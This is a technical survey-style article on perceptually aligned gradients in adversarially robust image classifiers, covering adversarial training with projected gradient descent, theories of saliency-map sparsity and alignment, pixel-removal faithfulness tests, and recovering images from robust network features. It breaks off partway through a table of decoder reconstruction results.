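# Perceptually aligned gradients and the representations of adversarially robust models

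## Adversarial training, input gradients and what perceptual alignment means

Some image classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients. An image classifier is a function, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "lorry". The input gradient of a score measures how much the score would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. A plot of this gradient looks like static for an ordinary network, but shows the edges and parts of objects for a network trained to withstand small changes designed to make it misclassify pictures. With a network trained this way, altering a picture along the gradient of another class's score also gradually gives it that class's features. The training objective does not directly reward either effect.

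Researchers described the effect in detail in 2018 and have since used it to generate images, explain classifiers' decisions and compare artificial with human vision. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that robust models tend to have aligned gradients and that training that promotes alignment can itself raise robustness.

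### Adversarial examples and threat models

Interest in robust training goes back to 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible perturbation could make an ordinary deep network misclassify an image. They found the perturbation by maximising the network's prediction error. It could also mislead a second network trained on a different subset of the data, so the effect was not specific to one training run. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one.

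The threat model is the set of perturbations that an attacker may add to an image. Ideally it would contain every change that leaves a human observer's answer the same. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) points out that this set can't be rigorously defined, so researchers use simpler substitutes. The L-infinity limit caps the change to any single pixel value at ε. The L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so an attacker may alter a few pixels strongly or many pixels faintly. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, Ganz and colleagues used ε = 8/255 for L-infinity and ε = 0.5 for L2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Both limits are crude, because they usually exclude small rotations and shifts of the picture that people barely notice.

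### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ so that the average loss L, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, becomes small on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this with a problem in two layers:

minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

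Here Δ is the threat model, the set of allowed perturbations. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the perturbation δ in Δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is the defender's task of choosing weights that keep even this worst-case loss small. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on it, even one found by a future attack. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the method depends on how well an attack approximates it.

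The attack that Mądry and colleagues chose is projected gradient descent (PGD). It works as follows:

1. Start at a random point inside the allowed set around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Take a short step of size α that raises the loss. Under an L-infinity limit the step usually keeps only the sign of each component, so that every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down.
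4. Project the result back into the allowed set. For L-infinity this means clipping each pixel's total change to the range from −ε to +ε; for L2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε if it has grown longer. Pixel values must also stay within their valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For L-infinity, one round of steps 2 to 4 reads

δₜ₊₁ = Proj( δₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x + δₜ, y) ) )

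The name includes "descent" because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss. A targeted version lowers the loss for the class the attacker wants. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), amounts to a single step of size ε.

Mądry and colleagues found that, for large ε, networks trained on one-step examples fitted that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD, which takes several steps. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses were close together, which suggests that gradient-based attacks seldom miss a much worse perturbation nearby. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step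 attack. A network of the same family reached 95.2% on unmodified images with ordinary training. These figures are from 2017 and are included only to illustrate the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unmodified images. Researchers now usually measure robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks.

In what follows, a robust model is one trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, and a standard model is one trained on unmodified images only.

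### The input gradient, smoothing and the score

PGD computes the input gradient, which is the derivative of a model's loss, or of one of its class scores, with respect to each pixel. Training already requires derivatives with respect to the weights, and extending the same calculation back one more step gives the derivatives with respect to the pixels. An attacker uses the input gradient to choose a direction in which to change the image. People who want to understand the model interpret it as showing which pixels matter, and often plot its size at each pixel as a saliency map.

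The second reading needs care when applied to standard models. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Classifying well therefore doesn't constrain what the gradients look like, but adversarial training does, because the attack inside the training loop uses them directly.

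Randomized smoothing is another way to make a network robust. It replaces the network's output for an image with its average output over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) explain in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that the smoothed network's prediction provably stays constant within an L2 ball around the image. The ball's radius grows with σ and with the gap between the two highest class scores.

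The score of a data distribution is the gradient of the log probability density with respect to the image, ∇ₓ log p(x), and is unrelated to a classifier's class scores. It points in the direction that makes the image more probable under that distribution. Diffusion models, which many current image generators use, estimate the score with a neural network and follow it to turn pure noise into an image. The score is a useful reference because it comes from a model of what images look like, whereas a classifier's gradient comes from a model that only has to tell classes apart.

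### The finding of 2018

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, mainly studied how adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified images. They present the perceptually aligned gradients as an unexpected benefit, but their analysis of the accuracy drop also helps make sense of the gradient images.

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others each correlate with it weakly. A classifier that averages the weak features exceeds 99% accuracy, but an attacker who can shift every feature slightly can reverse that average and reduce accuracy to 1% or less. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. They proved that the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy is unavoidable in this task, where any classifier with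 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

A linear classifier trained to separate handwritten fives from sevens showed a similar effect. The standard version gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlate with the label, while the robust version gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on ε. The input gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so the robust model's gradient is necessarily sparser. For deep networks, which are not linear, the evidence was visual.

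The first set of pictures showed the gradient of the loss at each pixel for standard and adversarially trained networks on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet whose classes the researchers had merged into a few broad animal groups. The researchers only scaled the gradients and clipped extreme values for display. The robust networks' gradients followed the edges and other visible features of the object, while the standard networks' gradients had no coherent pattern. Earlier researchers had needed extra techniques to extract anything comparable from a standard network.

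For the second set, Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD on test images with perturbation limits far larger than those used in training. They raised the L2 limit from 1 to 40 on Restricted ImageNet and from 0.314 to 4.7 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 perturbation of 40 changes each value by about a tenth of its full range, while a perturbation of 1 changes it by less than one of the 255 brightness levels. For standard models, the resulting images looked like the originals with added noise. For robust models, they showed salient characteristics of another class, and a viewer could often mistake them for members of that class. Blending the original linearly with the final image produced a smooth, plausible transition between the two classes.

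Tsipras and colleagues explained this by invariance. People do not react to tiny pixel changes, and adversarial training forces a network not to react to them either, so the network has to rely on features closer to the ones people use. This reasonably explains why fine noise disappears from the gradient, but less clearly why the remainder should look like an object, and they described their experiments as exploratory. They also conjectured that the smooth interpolations might come from the min-max problem that adversarial training shares with generative adversarial networks (an earlier type of image generator). Kaur and colleagues later saw similar images from smoothed networks trained without a min-max problem, which counts against the conjecture.

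Earlier work had found signs of this effect without adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues credit Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez, who penalised the size of the input gradient during training. On digits and characters, this produced more readable gradients and targeted adversarial examples that resembled the target class. Tsipras and colleagues also cite a 2015 presentation by Ian Goodfellow, in which attacks on a different kind of classifier, a radial basis function network with ordinary training, produced images resembling the target digit.

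### Three phenomena under one name

Kaur and colleagues coined the term "perceptually aligned gradients" in 2019. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) found that researchers had since used it for related but different observations, and they distinguished three.

In the narrow sense, perceptual alignment means that a robust model's gradient at a given image highlights the regions that matter for the class and leaves out distractors. Robust models also have generative capability, meaning that following the gradient of one class for many steps can produce a rudimentary image of that class. A third phenomenon involves SmoothGrad, a visualisation method that averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image and gives maps that look sharper than the plain gradients of a standard model.

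A model's input gradients can be readable at individual natural images without supporting image generation, which requires the gradient to stay useful over hundreds of steps, at points that no longer resemble any training image. SmoothGrad requires no robust training, but it is mathematically connected to robustness. The average of the gradients over noisy copies of an image equals the gradient of the average output over those copies, so a SmoothGrad map of any network is the plain input gradient of that network after randomized smoothing.

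According to Srinivas and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues used the term for the generative capability, and Ganz and colleagues used it for the readable gradient. But Ganz and colleagues, though they define the property by the meaning of the gradient, test for it by modifying images over many steps, which tests generation. Srinivas and colleagues kept one name for all three phenomena, as does most later work, so it is worth checking which of them each experiment measured.

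### The visual test and its weaknesses

The usual test is a targeted attack with a large ε. The experimenter picks a starting image x₀ and a target class t, then runs PGD to raise the network's output for t while staying within ε of x₀. The model passes if features of the target class appear in the resulting image.

Kaur and colleagues ran this on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, trained on ImageNet and smoothed with σ = 0.5. They allowed an L2 perturbation of 40 and took 300 steps, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The smoothed network and an adversarially trained one both produced recognisable elements of the target class, while the standard network produced grain. A change this large can alter what the picture shows, so such images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Tsipras and colleagues note that training against attacks of that strength would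 be impossible for the same reason.

The test is a convincing demonstration but a weak measurement. Ganz and colleagues call alignment a "qualitative trait" for which no metric existed. They also note that countless directions would make an image look more like a given class, so there is no single correct gradient to compare with. Ganz, Kaur, Tsipras and their colleagues all judged alignment by inspecting the figures themselves, without showing the images to independent viewers.

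The appearance of the images also depends on settings that have little to do with the model. Kaur and colleagues maximised the raw score of the target class because this gave more convincing pictures than minimising the usual cross-entropy loss. The added features were less developed with one noisy copy per step than with 20. They also used a step size of 2.8 for the standard network and 0.7 for the robust ones. These settings don't explain a contrast as stark as theirs, but a procedure tuned for good-looking output can't establish whether one robust model is better aligned than another.

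A noisy appearance does not rule out structure. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that perturbations which look meaningless individually can reveal recognisable shapes, in one example a frog, when averaged over several networks. Some of the visible difference between standard and robust models may therefore come from how much noise covers the signal.

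Visually pleasing explanations can also mislead. Srinivas and colleagues note that the search for them has produced striking saliency maps that do not depend on the model's behaviour. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measured the overlap between the directions in pixel space that account for 90% of the variation among natural images and the main directions of variation among the inputs that a model assigns to a class. Overlap rose with robustness, but even for the most robust models it was only slightly above chance. This measurement concerns whole sets of inputs, not gradients, so it does not contradict the visual evidence from gradients. It does mean that a model's gradients can look meaningful while most of the inputs it assigns to a class bear little relation to natural images. Instead of judging gradients by eye, Srinivas and colleagues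 compared them numerically with the score estimated by a diffusion model.

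## What the input gradients of robust classifiers show

Most of a robust model's saliency map is dark, and the bright part follows the object. These properties have partly different causes. Adversarial training under an L-infinity limit penalises a classifier for reacting to many pixels at once, which explains much of the darkness but does not by itself explain why the bright part follows the object. Neither property guarantees that the bright pixels are the ones the classifier relies on.

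### How an L-infinity attack penalises small weights

A linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, computes f(x) = w·x + b and predicts the sign of the result. The margin of an image is y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to ε does the most damage by moving each pixel the full distance in the harmful direction, δᵢ = −y·ε·sign(wᵢ). The margin then becomes

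y·f(x + δ) = y·f(x) − ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = y·f(x) − ε‖w‖₁

The sum of absolute values, ‖w‖₁, is the L1 norm of the weights. The input gradient of f is w, so training against this attack penalises the L1 norm of the gradient.

Suppose one pixel has a weight of 3 and a hundred others have weights of 0.1 each. The L1 norm is 3 + 10 = 13, so an attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the margin by 1.3, with 0.3 coming from the strong pixel and 1.0 from the hundred weak ones. If a pixel's value leans towards the correct label by s on average, it adds |wᵢ|·s to the average margin on unmodified images, and the attack takes away |wᵢ|·ε. When s is smaller than ε, any weight on that pixel lowers the average worst-case margin, so it is better to remove that weight. Tsipras and colleagues saw a cut-off of this kind in their robust classifier of fives and sevens. Ordinary training does not subtract the ε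 term and keeps the weak pixels because their faint cues add up to a useful one.

An L2 attack instead lowers the margin by ε times the Euclidean length of w, which is √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.16 in the example. Removing all hundred weak weights would shorten this to 3, a reduction of about 5%, whereas it would cut the L1 norm by 77%. L2 training therefore puts little pressure on a classifier to drop weak pixels.

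In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks Using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani and colleagues (2020) explained the sparsity theoretically for linear classifiers and measured it in networks trained with L-infinity attacks.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

The gradient of a neural network changes from image to image, so the linear argument doesn't carry over directly. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a counterpart for networks with two classes and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. They analyse a close relative of adversarial training that minimises the sum of three terms:

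- the average loss on unmodified images;
- ε times a penalty for how far an attacker can push the output towards the wrong class, per unit of ε;
- λ times the sum of the squared weights (weight decay).

This objective is the same as adversarial training only for certain loss functions, which do not include the usual cross-entropy. Lunk and colleagues call the two "loosely equivalent" and show that they give similar results in practice.

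The theorem describes a limit. The number n of training images and the number m of neurons grow without bound, while ε and λ shrink to zero at the same rate. They must shrink slowly enough that ε√m still grows without bound and ε√n outgrows a power of log n; one permitted choice is m = n with ε = λ = n^(−1/3). Under these conditions, networks that minimise the objective converge, at least along a subsequence, to a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all such classifiers, the limit is one that minimises

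∫ ‖∇f(x)‖₁ p(x) dx + α·C(f)

Here p is the density of the data, α is the limit of λ/ε, and C(f) measures how large the weights of a very wide network must be to represent f. The first term is the average L1 norm of the input gradient, so among equally accurate classifiers, training selects one with small gradients. L1 penalties also tend to produce gradients with many zeros. For a linear classifier with weights w, the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂.

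A two-dimensional example shows the selection. Lunk and colleagues drew points and labeled those inside a central square at random with equal odds, so any boundary through the square was equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a ragged boundary that followed individual training points. Training against L-infinity attacks produced straight segments parallel to the axes, along which the gradient has only one non-zero component. Training against L2 attacks also produced a short, smooth boundary, but it ran diagonally.

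Several of the theorem's assumptions differ from the conditions under which image classifiers are trained in practice. Practitioners train deep networks with a fixed ε such as 8/255, with no guarantee that training finds the minimum. The proof also requires the data density to be positive throughout the region considered. This excludes data confined to a data manifold, the low-dimensional surface in pixel space near which natural images are assumed to lie.

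The experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond the cases covered by the proof. In ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, L-infinity training reduced the average L1 norm of the gradient and raised the share of components below a fixed threshold. This happened even with a small ε that hardly affected accuracy. Shrinking the whole gradient uniformly also pushes more components below a fixed threshold, so Lunk and colleagues also used Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall scale and runs from 0, when all components have equal magnitude, to 1, when only one is non-zero. In two-layer networks trained to distinguish frogs from ships, Hoyer sparsity rose from about 0.12 with ordinary training to 0.20 with adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem. Even in the robust networks, most components were very small, but very few were exactly zero.

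When the same researchers trained with L2 attacks, Hoyer sparsity stayed level or fell slightly, as the theory suggests. Greater sparsity evidently can't fully explain why gradients come to resemble objects, because L2-robust networks, including the smoothed network in which Kaur and colleagues saw features of the target class emerge, also have readable gradients.

A tidy gradient map is also weak evidence that the image contains the class. Lunk and colleagues plotted the gradients of the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" scores for a picture of a hummingbird. The robust networks' maps were again sparser and more structured than the standard network's noisy maps.

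### Why the gradient resembles the image

A map with few bright pixels could still scatter them at random. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered a reason why the gradient should resemble the picture. They defined the robustness ρ(x) of a classifier at an image x as the distance to the decision boundary, meaning the L2 length of the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction. With g for the gradient of the predicted class's score, they defined alignment as

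α(x) = |⟨x, g⟩| / ‖g‖

where ⟨x, g⟩ multiplies image and gradient pixel by pixel and adds up the products. Alignment equals the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between image and gradient, so it is largest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image. (This α is unrelated to the constant in the theorem above.)

For a linear two-class classifier with no constant term, the distance from an image x to the decision boundary is |⟨x, w⟩| / ‖w‖. The alignment α(x) has the same formula, so it equals the robustness ρ(x), and the classifier can move its boundary away from an image only by aligning its weights more closely with that image. With a constant term b, the two can differ, but ρ(x) ≤ α(x) + |b| / ‖w‖.

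In a ReLU network, a class score is exactly ⟨x, g⟩, the inner product of the image and the score's gradient, plus a remainder that comes from the network's biases. Etmann and colleagues used this to bound a linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary by the alignment plus two error terms. One error term comes from the biases, and the other arises because the boundary depends on the difference between two class scores, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of only one. When the error terms are large, a network can be robust at an image even if its gradient doesn't resemble that image.

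To test the link, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at several settings. They varied robustness by penalizing the size of the input gradient rather than by adversarial training. Across networks, median alignment rose with median robustness, although it levelled off on MNIST. Across images within a single network, alignment and robustness correlated strongly in the MNIST example but not visibly in the ImageNet networks.

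Etmann and colleagues attributed the difference to nonlinearity, since an accurate ImageNet classifier can't be close to linear. The ImageNet networks became closer to linear as the penalty grew, as shown by the alignment term's share of one bound, which rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85. The ImageNet result has a further weakness: the products ⟨x, g⟩ were centred near zero, so the gradient resembled the negative of the image about as often as the image itself. The absolute value in the definition hides this. The rise in median alignment mostly reflects a wider spread of these products. The alignment value also depends on how the pixels are encoded, for example on the colour space and normalisation.

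Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, looked for the explanation in the data manifold instead. They trained a generative model on each dataset, used it to reconstruct adversarial examples, and used the distance between each example and its reconstruction to measure how far the example was from the manifold. Adversarial examples for robust networks lay closer to the manifold than those for standard networks, and closer still when training had used a larger ε. Consistent with this, *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports that the fraction of the gradient lying along the manifold was 0.68 for an L2-robust model and 0.31 for a standard one, and presents this difference as a reason to use adversarial training.

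Kim and colleagues conjectured that ordinary training tilts the decision boundary along directions in which the data hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. They illustrated this directly with a two-dimensional toy problem. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) object in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that such an example may be misleading, citing a theoretical result that the relationship it illustrates fails in more than two dimensions.

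### Whether the bright pixels matter to the prediction

Resemblance to the image is a poor test of an explanation, because a method that copied the image would pass. Kim and colleagues point to two older visualisation methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, whose sharp maps come from partially recovering the image and have little to do with the network's decision.

Kim and colleagues evaluated gradients by removing pixels rather than by eye. They blanked out the CIFAR-10 pixels that a network's gradient ranked as most important, trained a new network on the altered images and recorded the loss of accuracy, then did the same with the least important pixels. Gradients generally scored better when the training ε was larger, with one exception among L2-trained networks, but the networks with better-scoring gradients were less accurate on unmodified images.

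Shah and colleagues turned this into a direct comparison of the two ends of the ranking, which they named DiffROAR:

1. Train a standard or robust network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of its input gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy.
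4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

A positive result means the bright pixels carry more information about the label than the dark ones. A random ranking gives zero on average.

For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest. Simpler standard networks did better on photographs of house numbers, but no better than a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Robust networks scored above zero on all four datasets, and a larger training ε raised the score. With k at 20%, three other architectures scored roughly −5%, 2% and 1% after standard training, compared with about 15% after L-infinity training with ε = 6/255.

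The test depends on the new networks learning the same features as the original one. If they don't, it measures how informative the pixels are, which can differ from how much the original network used them. Without retraining, Shah and colleagues got inconsistent results, partly because blanked images are unlike the images the original network was trained on. So they built a dataset in which the relevant pixels are known in advance.

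### Feature leakage

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks stacked vertically in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, holds the same square pattern in every image, so it carries no information about the class. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the null block changed almost none of their predictions, so their decisions depended on the digit.

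The standard networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of L2-robust networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues proposed that the standard gradient also marks places where a digit appears in other images, and called this feature leakage. To test this, they put the digit in the top block of every image, and the standard networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit. Five other explanation methods, including SmoothGrad, also showed leakage on standard networks but not on robust ones.

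They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input consists of several blocks, and exactly one of them contains the signal, always from the same half of the blocks. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin solution whose gradient is equally large on every block that could contain the signal and zero on the rest. Ordinary training, if it converges, reaches a maximum-margin solution.

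Their paper left open how adversarial training suppresses leakage, but the L1 calculation suggests part of an answer. One version of their experiment used ten coordinates, five of which could carry a signal of size 1. A linear classifier with a weight of 1 on each of the five has a margin of 1 on every input. An L-infinity attack of 0.35, the limit used in the experiment, lowers that margin by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75 and flips the prediction. A network that reacts only to the coordinate carrying the signal loses just 0.35. A linear classifier can't change which coordinates it reacts to from one input to the next, but a network with a hidden layer can, and the adversarially trained one did.

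Whether leakage makes the standard gradient unfaithful depends on what the map is meant to show. The gradient is an exact derivative, and its marks in the null block may correctly reflect that drawing a digit there would change the output. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage is natural in hindsight. But they object that people usually read a saliency map as showing which parts of the image produced the prediction, and on that reading the marks in the null block are wrong. Robust training makes the two readings agree more closely.

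### Stability and human judgement

More recent measurements are less favourable to adversarial training on its own. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared standard networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an added smoothing block. This block follows the first convolutional or residual block. It blurs the feature maps with a small Gaussian filter, recombines the channels and adds the result to the unblurred maps. The block is present during training and stays in place afterwards.

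They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which Chalasani and colleagues had introduced for this purpose and which rises towards 1 as fewer pixels hold all the importance. For faithfulness they used ROAD, a removal test that fills in deleted pixels from their surroundings and needs no retraining. Relative output stability (ROS) divides the change in the map under a small perturbation by the change in the network's class scores, taking the worst case among perturbations that leave the prediction intact. The results for plain input gradients were:

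| Dataset and measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ROS (lower is more stable) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ROAD (higher is more faithful) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAD | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
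| ImageNette, sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette, ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, ROAD | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training alone made little difference to the faithfulness of the plain gradient, a much weaker effect than the one measured with DiffROAR. The two tests remove pixels differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. The small gains in sparsity on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, may reflect weak adversarial training. Bhusal and colleagues used ε = 1/255 there, compared with 0.1 on the other two datasets, and the network classified only 12.2% of images correctly under attack.

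Whether adversarial training made the maps more stable depended on the measure. Under added Gaussian noise, the maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of standard networks, and smoothing reduced the change further. But adversarial training worsened ROS on all three datasets. Smoothing recovered much of the loss on two of them and almost none on CIFAR-10, and it did not return ROS to the standard network's level on any of them. Part of the loss may come from how ROS is calculated. Adversarial training makes class scores less responsive to small perturbations, and a smaller change in the scores raises the ratio even if the map changes no more than before.

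Bhusal and colleagues also showed the maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 without knowing which network had produced them. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, and the averages were 2.08 for standard networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with smoothing. Ratings of trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed version as the easiest to understand, 27% the adversarial version and 15% the standard one. Some described the adversarial maps as sharper but incomplete, with parts of the object missing.

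These ratings support the visual impression of earlier researchers, since independent viewers shared it. They do not show that the students understood the networks better, because nobody asked them to predict a network's behaviour or find its mistakes. Shah and colleagues cite two studies of other explanation methods that give reason for caution. In one, people failed to identify defective models from such maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions. In the other, a randomised trial, explanations did not improve people's accuracy.

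## Recovering images from the features of robust networks

Researchers study a classifier's input gradients and also the internal representation of the whole image that it forms before computing class scores. One method, called feature inversion, tries to recover the image from this representation. Plain gradient descent recovers images that resemble the original from robust networks, but usually not from standard ones. A separately trained decoder can often recover a recognisable picture from standard networks too.

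### How the search works

Most inversion experiments on robust networks use the penultimate layer, whose activations the network combines linearly into class scores. These activations form the representation R(x). In a ResNet-50, R(x) has 2,048 numbers, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, inverted it as follows:

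1. Choose a target image x₂ and compute R(x₂).
2. Choose a starting image x₁, which can be another photograph or random noise.
3. Measure the distance ‖R(x) − R(x₂)‖₂ between the representations of the current image x and the target.
4. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the pixels of x, and change the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, in their case 10,000 times.

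The search uses only R(x₂), not the target's pixels, and includes nothing that favors natural-looking images. It applies to any differentiable encoder, including CLIP, which represents images and text in a shared space.

A linear example shows why the result depends on the network. Suppose R(x) = Wx, where W has 2,048 rows. Gradient descent can then only add multiples of these rows to the starting image, and it ends at

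x′ = x₁ + P(x₂ − x₁)

where P projects onto the space spanned by the rows. Everything outside that space stays as it was in the starting image. If the rows pointed in random directions, P would keep on average 2,048/150,528 of the squared difference between the two images, or about 1.4%. The result would match the target's representation exactly and still look like x₁ with some noise. If the rows looked like parts of objects, the same procedure would add visible parts. In a deep network, the input gradients of the individual features take the place of the rows and change from step to step.

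Standard networks behave much like the random case. Engstrom and colleagues easily constructed pairs of images that look completely different but have nearly the same representation. When they started from noise, the search returned images with no recognisable content.

Earlier researchers therefore added outside knowledge about images. According to *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi in 2015 added a penalty for unnatural images to the search. One common penalty grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Without the penalty, the result did not resemble a natural image. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) instead trained a second network to turn representations back into images. This second network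 recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers of a standard network, and even from the standard network's predicted class probabilities.

Engstrom and colleagues object that such additions make it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network being studied. But adversarial training is also a prior, as they acknowledge in their paper's title. It constrains the network during training rather than the image during the search. The resulting pictures are therefore faithful to the robust network, but they do not show what a standard network has learned.

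### Inversion, interpolation and single features

Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet, with an L2 limit of 3. On Restricted ImageNet, the robust network classified 92.4% of unmodified images correctly and 81.9% under a 20-step PGD attack. The standard network scored 98.0% and 4.7%.

Inverting the robust network gave images that shared the target's main visible features but didn't match it exactly. This held for randomly chosen targets, and whether the inversion started from different photographs or from noise. It also held when the targets were structured random patterns or came from ImageNet classes absent from the training data, so the representation captures more than is needed to sort images into the nine training classes.

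In one test, the researchers limited how far the search could move from the starting image and recorded how closely it could match the target's representation. The search found a close match after a small change with the standard network, but with the robust network it needed a limit far larger than the perturbations used in training. Adversarial training directly controls the network's behaviour only within a small distance of each training image, so this result shows that its effect extends much further. Even under tight limits, where the match was poor, some features of the target appeared in the image.

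The same search can interpolate between two photographs, x₁ and x₂, by finding an image whose representation is close to a weighted average of theirs, λR(x₁) + (1 − λ)R(x₂), for values of λ between 0 and 1. Robust networks produced plausible intermediate images without the double exposure that results from averaging pixels, whereas the images from standard networks looked much like pixel averages.

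To visualise a single feature, Engstrom and colleagues changed an image's pixels to increase one coordinate of R(x), without a target to match. In standard networks this usually produced meaningless patterns or an image close to the starting point. In robust networks, a given coordinate produced the same recognisable concept from different starting images. For two randomly chosen coordinates, the test photographs with the highest activations also contained that concept, which is evidence that it was not an artefact of the search.

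This gives a simple way to edit images. The researchers started from a photograph and raised a chosen coordinate until it exceeded all the others. This added stripes or red limbs while keeping most of the original content. The evidence for interpolation, visualisation and editing is almost entirely example images, although the researchers chose many of the photographs and features at random.

### Decoders for robust features

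Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, replaced the search with a trained decoder. They froze a classifier and trained the decoder, which had the classifier's architecture in reverse, to reconstruct images from the output of one of the classifier's convolutional layers. They used the same decoder design for the standard and robust versions of each classifier, so a more powerful decoder can't explain the difference between their reconstructions.

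Three measures compare the reconstructions with the originals. PSNR rises by about 3 decibels each time the squared pixel error halves. SSIM compares local structure and reaches 1 for identical images. LPIPS measures the distance between the two images' features in another neural network, so lower is better. The table gives average results for decoders trained to match both the pixels and the classifier's features.

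| Classifier and data | Values in features / in image | PSNR, standard / robust | SSIM, standard / robust | LPIPS, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 9,216 / 150,528 | 14.5 / 17.2 | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.60 |
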